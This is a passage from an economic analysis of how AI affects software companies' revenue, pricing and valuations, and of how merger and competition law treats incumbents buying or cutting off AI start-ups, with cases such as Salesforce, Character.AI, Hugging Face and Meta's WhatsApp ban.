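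A small change in investors' forecasts can change a share price a lot. A mid-April article on Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that software companies were trading at about 21 times their expected yearly earnings, down from almost 40 the previous July. In the formula given earlier for the value of an innovation, that multiple is 1 divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate of replacement. Investors who expect profits to grow subtract the growth rate from that sum. The result was about 2.5 per cent (1/40) in July and 4.8 per cent (1/21) in April. Investors only had to raise their estimate of the yearly risk of replacement by 2.3 percentage points, or lower their estimate of growth by the same amount, to cut the value of these companies nearly in half.

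The recovery was just as large. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the fund rose 41 per cent, from about $79 on 13 April to $111.31 on 12 October. It was still slightly below its level a year earlier.

Profit forecasts improved too, though by much less. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports that analysts expected the profits of large American software companies to grow by 20.6 per cent in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8 per cent at the end of March. This revision raises expected profits by only about 6 per cent. Most of the rebound therefore came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit, and Ehsan warns that one season of weak forecasts could reverse it.

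By late November investors no longer treated software as a single industry. Emily Herbert (2026), in a *Financial Times* article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, reports that shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72 and 89 per cent for the year. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30 per cent, and shares in Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, were down 58 per cent.

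### Three sets of results

Three companies that had all bet heavily on AI reported quarterly results on 2 December, with very different outcomes.

| | Salesforce | Snowflake | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $1.74 billion | $53.2 million |
| Change from a year earlier | +13% | +43% | −29% |
| Forecast | Growth of 8–10% next quarter | Full-year product revenue raised to $6.23 billion | Full-year forecast withdrawn |
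| Shares after hours | Down more than 10% | Up more than 10% | Down 16% |

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), $470 million of its third-quarter revenue came from Informatica, a data management company it had bought. Liu Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calculates that revenue grew by about 9 per cent without Informatica. Salesforce (2025) reported the same growth rate for the same quarter a year earlier, before it owned Informatica. Its older business therefore seems to be growing at about the same rate as before.

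Salesforce's operating cash flow fell 29 per cent, even though its operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 per cent. Some of the fall is probably due to the $25 billion of debt the company issued to buy back its own shares, and in May it revised its forecast of cash flow growth to reflect this borrowing (Salesforce, 2026). The fall is therefore poor evidence that Salesforce is losing customers to AI.

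Salesforce's weak forecast of 8 to 10 per cent growth next quarter is also less alarming than it looks, because the comparison quarter already includes some revenue from Informatica. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that investors were still disappointed because analysts had expected a higher forecast.

Snowflake stores companies' data and charges mainly for the computing they use to analyse it. AI products need a lot of data, so they bring Snowflake business. Liu reports that Snowflake's product revenue grew 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent a year earlier, while its gross margin on products (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing them) fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent. Snowflake attributed part of the fall to AI work, which has lower margins. Its managers said they cared more for now about getting customers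 to adopt AI products than about gross margin, according to the Chinese financial news service Zhitong Caijing (2026).

These figures imply that the cost of providing Snowflake's products rose by about two thirds in a year, to roughly $460 million, while its gross profit on them rose by about 39 per cent. Much of that cost presumably goes to cloud companies and model developers, so these suppliers are taking a larger share of Snowflake's revenue. Snowflake has also promised to spend several billion dollars on Microsoft's cloud over about five years (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*).

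C3.ai was selling AI applications to large companies well before ChatGPT. Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast* (2026) reports that the company's main product is now C3 Code, which builds applications from a plain description, and that it no longer sells its older platform and applications separately. The company said this change made its results harder to predict.

The change cannot explain most of the fall in revenue, which happened earlier. In September, StockStory's *C3.ai (NYSE:AI) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026) put the previous quarter's revenue at $52.4 million, already down about 25%, so sales have recently been roughly flat. It is unclear how many customers left for a rival, built their own tools or decided the applications weren't worth the money. But C3.ai shows that starting early in AI doesn't protect a firm when the technology changes.

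### Why charging per user stops working

Business software companies have usually charged for each person who uses a product. This worked well while customers were hiring. If an AI agent does the work of several employees, the customer needs fewer subscriptions, even if it relies on the software as much as before.

Suppose a customer pays a software company $50 a month for each of 100 employees to use a program, and serving each employee costs the company $5 a month. An agent then takes over the work of 40 employees, which amounts to 20,000 tasks a month. If another company supplies the agent, the software company loses 40 subscriptions. If the software company supplies the agent itself, it can charge for each task, but it has to pay for the AI model, say $0.04 a task.

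| What the software company charges for | Monthly revenue | Monthly cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 | 90% |
| 60 users | $3,000 | $300 | $2,700 | 90% |
| 60 users, and 20,000 tasks at $0.10 | $5,000 | $1,100 | $3,900 | 78% |
| 60 users, and 20,000 tasks at $0.06 | $4,200 | $1,100 | $3,100 | 74% |

Charging by the task lets the company pass on the cost of AI and replace some of the lost revenue. The closer competition pushes the price to the cost of the model, the less profit the company keeps. A falling gross margin can be misleading, because in this example the company that loses the agent's work to another firm keeps its 90 per cent margin but loses the most profit.

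Liu cites advice from the Boston Consulting Group that software companies can accept gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent on new AI products at first. Some products that depend on the most advanced models may never reach the 80 to 90 per cent that used to be common. Liu also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents could affect up to $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Both firms sell advice to the industry, and Gartner's figure is a forecast of spending at risk, not spending lost.

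Salesforce now offers pricing per conversation and per action its agents take. It also lets customers reach their data through the model developers' own products. Its new ChatGPTforce plug-in lets sales staff update records by talking to ChatGPT, and Salesforce had already built similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. This keeps Salesforce useful to people who prefer to work in ChatGPT, but if they rarely open Salesforce itself, their employer may question whether each of them needs a subscription.

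### Chegg

Chegg, which sells homework help to students, had nothing to delay its loss of customers. Its revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was 43 per cent lower than a year earlier. In May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. When Chegg cut 45 per cent of its staff in October 2025, it blamed both AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

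Chegg gave two reasons for losing customers. Students could get answers from ChatGPT, often for free, and fewer students found Chegg because Google had begun to answer questions at the top of its search results. Chegg sued Google over this in February 2025, so it had an interest in stressing Google's part. It is hard to say how much each contributed. In either case, large suppliers of AI took Chegg's customers, a possibility that the usual picture of a start-up overtaking an incumbent leaves out.

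Chegg is a poor guide to how fast Salesforce might lose customers, because a student can cancel a monthly subscription and has few records to move, while a company may have ten years of sales history in Salesforce. Chegg may be a better guide for software that people use occasionally and on their own.

### Was the panic misplaced?

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, argue that investors had it backwards, because AI models are becoming interchangeable while the customer data inside Salesforce is becoming more valuable. Agents need that data to do anything useful, they argue. An agent trying to close a sale has to look up the customer, record the conversation and store the contract somewhere. They point out that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion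 within 18 months of its launch.

This is a good argument that customers will keep Salesforce, but a weaker one that they will keep paying as much. A customer could leave all its data where it is and still cut its subscriptions by 40 per cent. Agentforce's $1.5 billion is only about 3 per cent of the revenue Salesforce expects this year, so it could not yet make up for a large fall in subscriptions. The data matters as a complementary asset only if Salesforce can charge for agents' access to it.

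The more pessimistic reading is that contracts are delaying the damage. Suppose a software company's customers sign three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year, and every customer cuts spending by 30 per cent on renewal. Revenue from existing customers falls by only 10 per cent of its original level a year for three years. If price rises and new customers add 15 per cent a year, the company reports growth throughout. With five-year contracts, the yearly fall would be 6 per cent.

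Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts on 2 December that subscriptions for customers' employees were "durable" and that the company had lengthened its contracts. Longer contracts would postpone any losses, but they are also some evidence for Benioff's view, because customers who expected to need far fewer subscriptions would presumably refuse to sign them without a large discount. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management whom Jose quotes, expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

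The delay cannot explain everything. Snowflake's customers are using more, even though they can reduce their use more easily than Salesforce's customers can drop subscriptions mid-contract. Snowflake's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' spending with what they spent a year earlier, rose from 126 to 129 per cent in one quarter.

### What the year says about the three predictions

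The prediction that incumbents will adopt AI and stay in the market has matched events best so far. Salesforce has kept growing, and Snowflake is growing faster because of AI. But one year gives customers on multi-year contracts little time to switch, and both companies were unusually well placed because they hold their customers' data.

AI-native start-ups have shown little sign yet of taking markets from large software companies. Some have sold themselves to incumbents instead. Salesforce paid $3.6 billion for Fin, which automates customer service, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which does similar work. The start-ups may still have put pressure on prices or made Salesforce more willing to change what it charges for, but neither effect appears in its revenue.

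The prediction about suppliers is right that AI raises software companies' costs and brings model developers into their markets. It has been wrong about profits, at least at Snowflake, where gross profit rose along with payments to suppliers. Chegg fits the prediction better, although its suppliers did not raise their fees and its customers instead went straight to an AI company.

Ehsan suggests watching net revenue retention, the number of paid users and the move to charging by use. Retention would be most informative for customers whose contracts have just come up for renewal. If retention falls, it also matters whether the money goes to a start-up, the customer's own programmers or a model developer. If retention holds up, gross profit per customer would show whether the software company is keeping the money or passing it on, since a customer's extra spending on AI can raise the company's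 revenue without raising its profit.

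## Merger control when existing firms buy AI entrants

Salesforce chose to buy Fin and agreed to buy Cresta instead of competing with them. For many incumbents, buying an AI start-up is the easiest way to respond to it, and merger control is the main legal check on such purchases.

In the running example, the two firms earn 500 between them as rivals and would earn 625 as one firm that used only the cheaper method. Because of this efficiency effect, the incumbent would pay up to 525 for the entrant, which would accept anything above 400. After the acquisition, customers would pay 75 instead of 70 and buy 25 units instead of 30.

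Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, equals Q²/2 in this market. The merger reduces it from 450 to 312.5, so customers lose 137.5, while the firms gain 125. The two figures are close because the merger also lowers the cost of making the incumbent's ten units from 60 to 50 each. Competition authorities generally credit such savings only if customers share in them, which they don't here because the price rises.

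An authority could easily object to this merger once the entrant holds two thirds of the market, because the HHI would rise from 5,556 to 10,000, far more than the increase at which American agencies presume harm. But if the incumbent buys the entrant a month before the entrant's first sale, the HHI is 10,000 both before and after the deal, although customers lose just as much.

### Buying a product to shelve it

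Many start-ups are sold before their product is finished. Suppose the entrant still has to spend k before it can sell anything. It would earn a profit of 400 once in the market, so on its own it would finish the product if k were below 400. An incumbent that owned the technology would already be earning 400 from the old method, and finishing the product would add only 225. If k is between 225 and 400, the entrant would launch a cheaper service on its own, but an incumbent that bought it would shelve the product.

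| Remaining cost k | Entrant's value on its own | Most the incumbent would pay | What happens to the technology after a sale | Price without a sale | Price after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 425 | Incumbent uses it | 70 | 75 |
| 300 | 100 | 300 | Incumbent shelves it | 70 | 80 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | Neither firm would finish it | 80 | 80 |

When k is 300, the sale is what economists call a killer acquisition. The incumbent will pay up to three times what the start-up is worth on its own for a product it does not intend to sell. When k is 100, the product stays on the market and the sale only ends competition.

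*Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, covers more than 16,000 projects in the drug industry, where databases record how far each project has got. It compares projects bought by firms that already had a drug treating the same kind of illness in the same way with projects bought by firms that had no such drug. Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were nearly a quarter less likely to continue in development. Disruption from the takeover itself is unlikely to explain this gap, because it should have affected both groups about equally. The gap was larger where the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years to run, which suggests that buyers were protecting profits they already earned. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of all acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, a fairly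 low share because most buyers had no overlapping drug.

Killer acquisitions, in which the buyer shelves the target's product to avoid competing with it, are probably a smaller share of deals in AI applications than in drugs. A drug project is often sold with years of expensive trials ahead of it, so shelving it saves the buyer a lot of money, whereas much AI software is nearly ready to sell when a buyer appears. Shelving a product also achieves little if another start-up can rebuild it on a rented model. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch, in *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products, but Gautier and Lamesch found only one likely killer acquisition, because the buyers usually seemed to want the staff or the technology for their own products. An authority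 that looks only for discontinued products would therefore raise false alarms, and it would miss acquisitions that end competition while the product stays on sale.

### Does the prospect of a sale bring in start-ups?

Venture capitalists often defend such sales by arguing that the prospect of selling encourages people to found companies. Suppose the two firms in the example split the 125 they gain from merging, so the entrant's founders receive 462.5. If founding the company costs 430, the founders will enter only if they can sell. Customers then pay 75, more than the 70 they would pay if the two firms competed but less than the 80 they would pay if nobody had founded the company. If founding it costs 300, the founders would have entered anyway, so the sale only raises the price from 70 to 75.

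A ban on such sales would therefore help customers if most start-ups are cheap to found relative to what they can earn. AI is making them cheaper to found, which somewhat weakens the venture capitalists' argument. Founders can also sell to a company outside the market, such as a business software firm with a large sales force and no payroll product. That buyer should be willing to pay about 400, or more if it can sell the service to its own customers. The market would still have two competitors after the sale.

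The prospect of a sale can even attract start-ups that don't benefit customers. When k is 300, founders might start a company whose profits could never repay their investment, because an incumbent would pay up to 300 to remove it from the market.

Some evidence suggests that investors respond to the chance of selling the firms they fund. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov, in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017), found that venture investment rose after periods with many acquisitions and after countries passed laws that made takeovers easier. But they studied takeovers in general, and a policy that stopped only dominant firms from buying their likely rivals would still allow most takeovers.

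Other economists think that purchases by dominant firms discourage entry, creating a "kill zone" around them in which investors will not fund start-ups. In *Kill Zone* (2020), Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales explain how this could happen even when the buyer pays a good price. Keen early users learn a new service if they expect it to become better than the dominant one. If they expect the dominant firm to buy it and absorb its features, they may wait for those features instead of switching. The start-up then has fewer users, so it sells for less and investors become less willing to fund it. Kamepalli and colleagues found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 per cent, relative to the rest of the software industry, in the three years after large acquisitions by Google and Facebook.

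That estimate rests on only a handful of large deals, and dominant firms may tend to buy when a field is at its most fashionable. *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation* (Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer, 2022) examined several hundred purchases by large technology companies and found that investment in the same field rose afterwards, though the effect soon faded. The broader sample makes a general kill zone unlikely, but it could mask a fall in investment after the few purchases that removed a serious rival.

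Large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, but *Competition in the age of AI* finds that AI start-ups still attract a great deal of venture capital. AI as a whole therefore does not look like a kill zone, a market in which incumbents' acquisitions discourage investment in new firms. The paper does not show how many of the acquired start-ups would have competed with their buyers.

### Licence-and-hire deals

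An incumbent can get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, it hires the founders and leading researchers and pays to license the start-up's technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection, a chatbot developer, in March 2024, and Amazon did it with Adept, which built AI agents, that June. Fortune (2024) described such deals as a new blueprint for large technology companies. At least six took place between the start of 2024 and the summer of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Some were rescues. OODA Loop (2024) reported that start-ups were struggling to survive and asking large companies to bail them out.

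American law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before they buy shares or assets above a certain value ($133.9 million in 2026). Hiring a start-up's employees does not count as buying either. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one, which leaves the start-up free to use the technology and license it to others, generally does not. The agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they may learn of it only from the news, and by then the researchers may already have moved.

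These deals do not always harm competition. Suppose the incumbent in the example hires some of the entrant's engineers, licenses its method and cuts its own unit cost to 50. If the entrant keeps competing as before, the price falls from 70 to 66.7 and customers gain. If the entrant collapses without those engineers, the incumbent becomes a monopolist and charges 75, as it would after a merger. The two firms together earn 556 if the entrant survives and 625 if it fails, so the people negotiating the deal have more money to share if it fails.

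### What happened to Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. People use it to talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them made by other users. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue.

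In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models. It also hired both founders and dozens of their staff. Google paid so much mainly to rehire one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by CTech. The remaining employees took ownership of the company, so much of the money probably went to its earlier investors.

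Character.AI then gradually stopped building its own models and instead adapted open-weight models, which cost less. Futurism pointed out, however, that the company's own models had been a large part of its value to investors.

Within weeks of the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Other families then sued as well. The claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, and the companies agreed to settle them in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

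The lawsuits were expensive, but Character.AI would have lost money even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the company's chief executive gave the bankruptcy court.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing in 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing in 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7 million |
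| Highest revenue in any month, including advertising | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it ever took in. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company acknowledged in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Staff who doubted that the company would survive began to leave. Siegler (2026) writes in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026, and that he took much of the technical team with him.

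Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The auction that followed ended with a bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition for the platform and a bid of $20 million from Disney for a non-exclusive licence and some legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Together, the bids equal about 2 per cent of what Google paid. A court hearing on the sales is set for 7 and 8 December.

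Character.AI's buyer intends to keep the service running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the investment fund Octave Fund I owns the buyer and that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' private conversations.

It is unclear how far Google's deal caused the failure. Character.AI was already spending heavily in 2024, so it might have failed sooner without the deal. But developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have survived large losses by repeatedly raising new money, and Google hired the founders, who would have been most likely to persuade investors to keep funding Character.AI. The deal probably hastened the decline of a company already in trouble.

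The harm to competition seems small so far. Users kept the service for two more years and may keep it under the new owner. The market lost a developer of language models, but many others have entered since. Google also soon lost its most expensive recruit, Shazeer, who now works at OpenAI.

### How authorities have treated these deals

In May 2025, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that the US Department of Justice had begun to examine whether Google structured the Character.AI agreement to avoid a merger review. No court case appears to have followed. The department has since been examining whether Nvidia did the same in a much larger deal, in which it paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired Groq's top executives, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*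 (Stan, 2026).

In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business even if the company the team leaves still exists. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and put little competitive pressure on Microsoft.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but dropped the case that same month because it had no power to review the deal. Germany's competition authority concluded that such a deal could fall under its merger rules, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for them to apply. In Europe, a licence-and-hire deal can therefore count as a merger even if nobody buys the company. Whether authorities can review it depends more on the start-up's size, and an ordinary purchase can also escape review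 if the start-up is too small.

### Small revenue, large price

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models and data, for $12.93 billion. Fang Chengye (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Yam, reports that up to $1 billion of that is to persuade staff to stay. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue.

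The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A second test lowers that figure to €100 million for companies with substantial sales in several member states. Hugging Face's revenue is too low for the main test and probably for the second. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a start-up whose service is mostly free or whose product is new, although it is a reasonable guide for a steel company.

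Hugging Face matters to competition because many companies use it to find open-weight models, which limit what closed developers can charge. Nvidia has a good reason to keep those models plentiful, since people need chips to run them. But if it owned Hugging Face, it might steer users towards its own chips. Stan reports that the Department of Justice is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point and a way to hurt rivals. By late October the department had not publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth American review. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate.

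The European Commission can also review a merger below its thresholds if member states refer it under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation. From 2021 the Commission encouraged them to refer even deals that they had no power to review themselves, and it used such referrals to block the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which was developing a cancer test. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may not refer such deals, which ended the Inflection case.

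Some countries have given their authorities power to "call in" small deals that worry them. In 2024, Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies get more work out of their AI chips. Italy referred the deal to the European Commission, which approved it without conditions that December. Nvidia completed the purchase but still went to court, arguing that the Commission should not have accepted the referral. An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

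The ruling could decide whether the European Commission can use the same route to review the Hugging Face purchase. If Nvidia wins, Germany and Austria might still be able to review it, because both also apply a test based on the price of the deal, but only if Hugging Face has enough business there. If Nvidia loses, companies that buy small AI start-ups will have to allow for a review in almost any EU country with a call-in power, even after a deal has closed.

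A test based on purchase price makes more economic sense than one based on turnover, because the price can reflect the competition the buyer expects to avoid. In the shelving example, this is why the incumbent would pay up to 300 for a start-up worth 100. But buyers can escape a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of overlapping drug projects clustered just under the American threshold, which is based on price, and that unusually many of those projects ended soon afterwards. Call-in powers avoid this problem but leave buyers unsure whether a small deal is final. Britain has tried a compromise since 2025. Its authority can review a purchase by a firm with at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million of British turnover, however small the target, as long as the target has some link to the country.

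An authority takes a risk when it waits to see how a purchase turns out. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the deal in 2020 and lost in November 2025. The judge found that by then the company faced too much competition from TikTok and YouTube to count as a monopolist.

### Judging a rival that may never grow

Once an authority has the power to review a deal, it still has to decide whether the start-up would have become a serious competitor. Most start-ups would not. Suppose a start-up has a 20 per cent chance of becoming the entrant in the example and otherwise disappears, leaving the incumbent alone with its old method. Consumer surplus is 450 if it succeeds and 200 if it fails:

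0.2 × 450 + 0.8 × 200 = 250

If the incumbent buys it and has the same chance of making the technology work, the average is lower:

0.2 × 312.5 + 0.8 × 200 = 222.5

The purchase harms customers on average, but an authority that had to prove harm was more likely than not would have to allow it, because the start-up would probably have failed anyway. If the incumbent's engineers, data and customers raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, however, the average would be about 256, and customers would be slightly better off with the sale. The authority therefore needs to estimate both the start-up's chances and how much the incumbent would improve them, and neither is easy to estimate from the files of a company with 15 employees.

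Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a dominant firm can break the law by buying a start-up to remove a "nascent" threat, meaning a small firm that could grow into a significant rival or help other rivals grow. The start-up does not have to be likely to succeed. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge may want firmer evidence of what the start-up would have become.

The European Commission's guidelines on mergers between competitors date from 2004. Under them, buying a potential competitor raises concerns if the target already restrains the buyer or is significantly likely to grow into an effective competitor, and if too few other potential competitors would remain. The Commission began revising its merger guidelines in May 2025, consulted on topics including innovation and future competition, and planned to adopt new guidelines by the end of 2026.

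When an existing firm buys an AI start-up, the effect on competition could depend heavily on how many other potential competitors remain. Losing one start-up may not matter much if others can rent the same model, but a start-up with a banking licence or years of corrected tax returns would be much harder to replace.

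## Competition rules on access to models, data and customers

An incumbent that can't or doesn't want to buy a start-up may still be able to cut it off from the customers, data or software it needs. Such foreclosure can be profitable, for the reasons given earlier. Whether it is legal depends on the incumbent's market power and the method it uses.

American law restricts a firm acting alone only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. Courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market, and they usually expect a much larger share. The EU presumes that a firm with at least 50 per cent of a market is dominant, and it sometimes treats firms with smaller shares as dominant. A software company with 55 per cent of its market could therefore face a case in the EU but not in the United States.

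The table shows what else has to be proved in a case. In both jurisdictions, the firm can defend its conduct by giving a good reason for it, such as security.

| Method | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access from the start | Almost never illegal | Rivals cannot do without access, and the refusal would eliminate their competition |
| Withdrawing access | The firm gave up short-term profit in order to exclude a rival | The withdrawal could shut rivals out; they need not depend on access if the firm built the platform for others to use |
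| Tying one product to another | The firm has power over the first product and forces buyers to take the second; for software platforms, the harm to competition must outweigh the benefits | The firm is dominant in the first product, gives buyers no real choice about the second, and could shut rivals out |
| Favouring its own service | No separate rule; the harm to competition must outweigh the benefits | The firm departs from competition on the merits and could shut rivals out |
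| Withholding customers' data | Same as refusing or withdrawing access | Same as refusing or withdrawing access, but customers also have rights to move data |
| Pricing below cost | The price is below the cost of the extra output, and the firm is likely to recover its losses later | The price is below average variable cost, or below average total cost as part of a plan to eliminate a rival |

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

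Meta, which owns WhatsApp, provides a programming interface that businesses can use to connect their systems to the app, as an airline might do to answer passengers. Developers of AI assistants used it to let people chat on WhatsApp with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

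Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), had already ordered Meta on 24 December to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission was investigating too. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta then offered rivals access for a fee in March and free access for one month in May. Ribera, who runs EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for rivals to stay in business on WhatsApp.

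On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. Such an order requires an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover.

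The Commission has used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001, under the earlier rules, it issued a similar order against IMS Health, a supplier of data on drug sales. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* recounts that a court suspended that order within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning. The Commission later withdrew the order.

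Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

The case could depend on whether chatbot providers need access to WhatsApp. People can use ChatGPT through its own website and app, so WhatsApp is useful to a chatbot but hardly essential. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a newspaper's demand to use a competitor's home-delivery network, because the newspaper had other ways to reach readers. If the same rule applied to WhatsApp, Meta would probably win.

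In February 2025, however, the court narrowed that rule. Google had refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that a dominant firm can break the law by refusing an app access to a platform it built for others to use, even if the app could survive without it. The European Commission similarly describes WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, but that test seems too strict if the 2025 ruling covers WhatsApp. Meta could argue that the ruling doesn't, because it built the interface for airlines and shops to serve their customers, not to distribute chatbots.

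The newer rule may lead some companies to open their platforms less. A firm that opens its platform may have to keep it open, while plaintiffs suing a firm that never opened its platform must meet the stricter test.

An American court would probably have let Meta's ban stand. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against the owner of three ski mountains in Aspen that had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, giving up profitable sales to hurt its competitor. Meta seems to have given up little by removing AI assistants from WhatsApp, because it had let them use it free of charge. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook's general policy of refusing competing apps access to its programming interfaces did not break the Sherman Act.

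### Model developers that cut off customers

An application company can lose access to a model just as suddenly. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf made a coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, so Windsurf was a competitor as well as a customer.

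Neither American nor EU law would have helped Windsurf much, because Anthropic was one of several developers of good coding models and was unlikely to count as dominant. Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, and its users could connect their own Claude accounts. An application company can probably best protect itself by keeping its product working with several models and negotiating a longer notice period.

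Authorities have a better chance of proving that a firm has power over its customers in the chip industry. Bologa reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to many chip companies, over its move into selling data centre chips in competition with them.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

AI agents could help entrants by comparing sellers for a customer, but only if shops give the agents access. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant and has tried to block Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop for users.

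When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it.

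Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a strong precedent in a 2016 ruling, described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had voluntarily shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district court banned Comet's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

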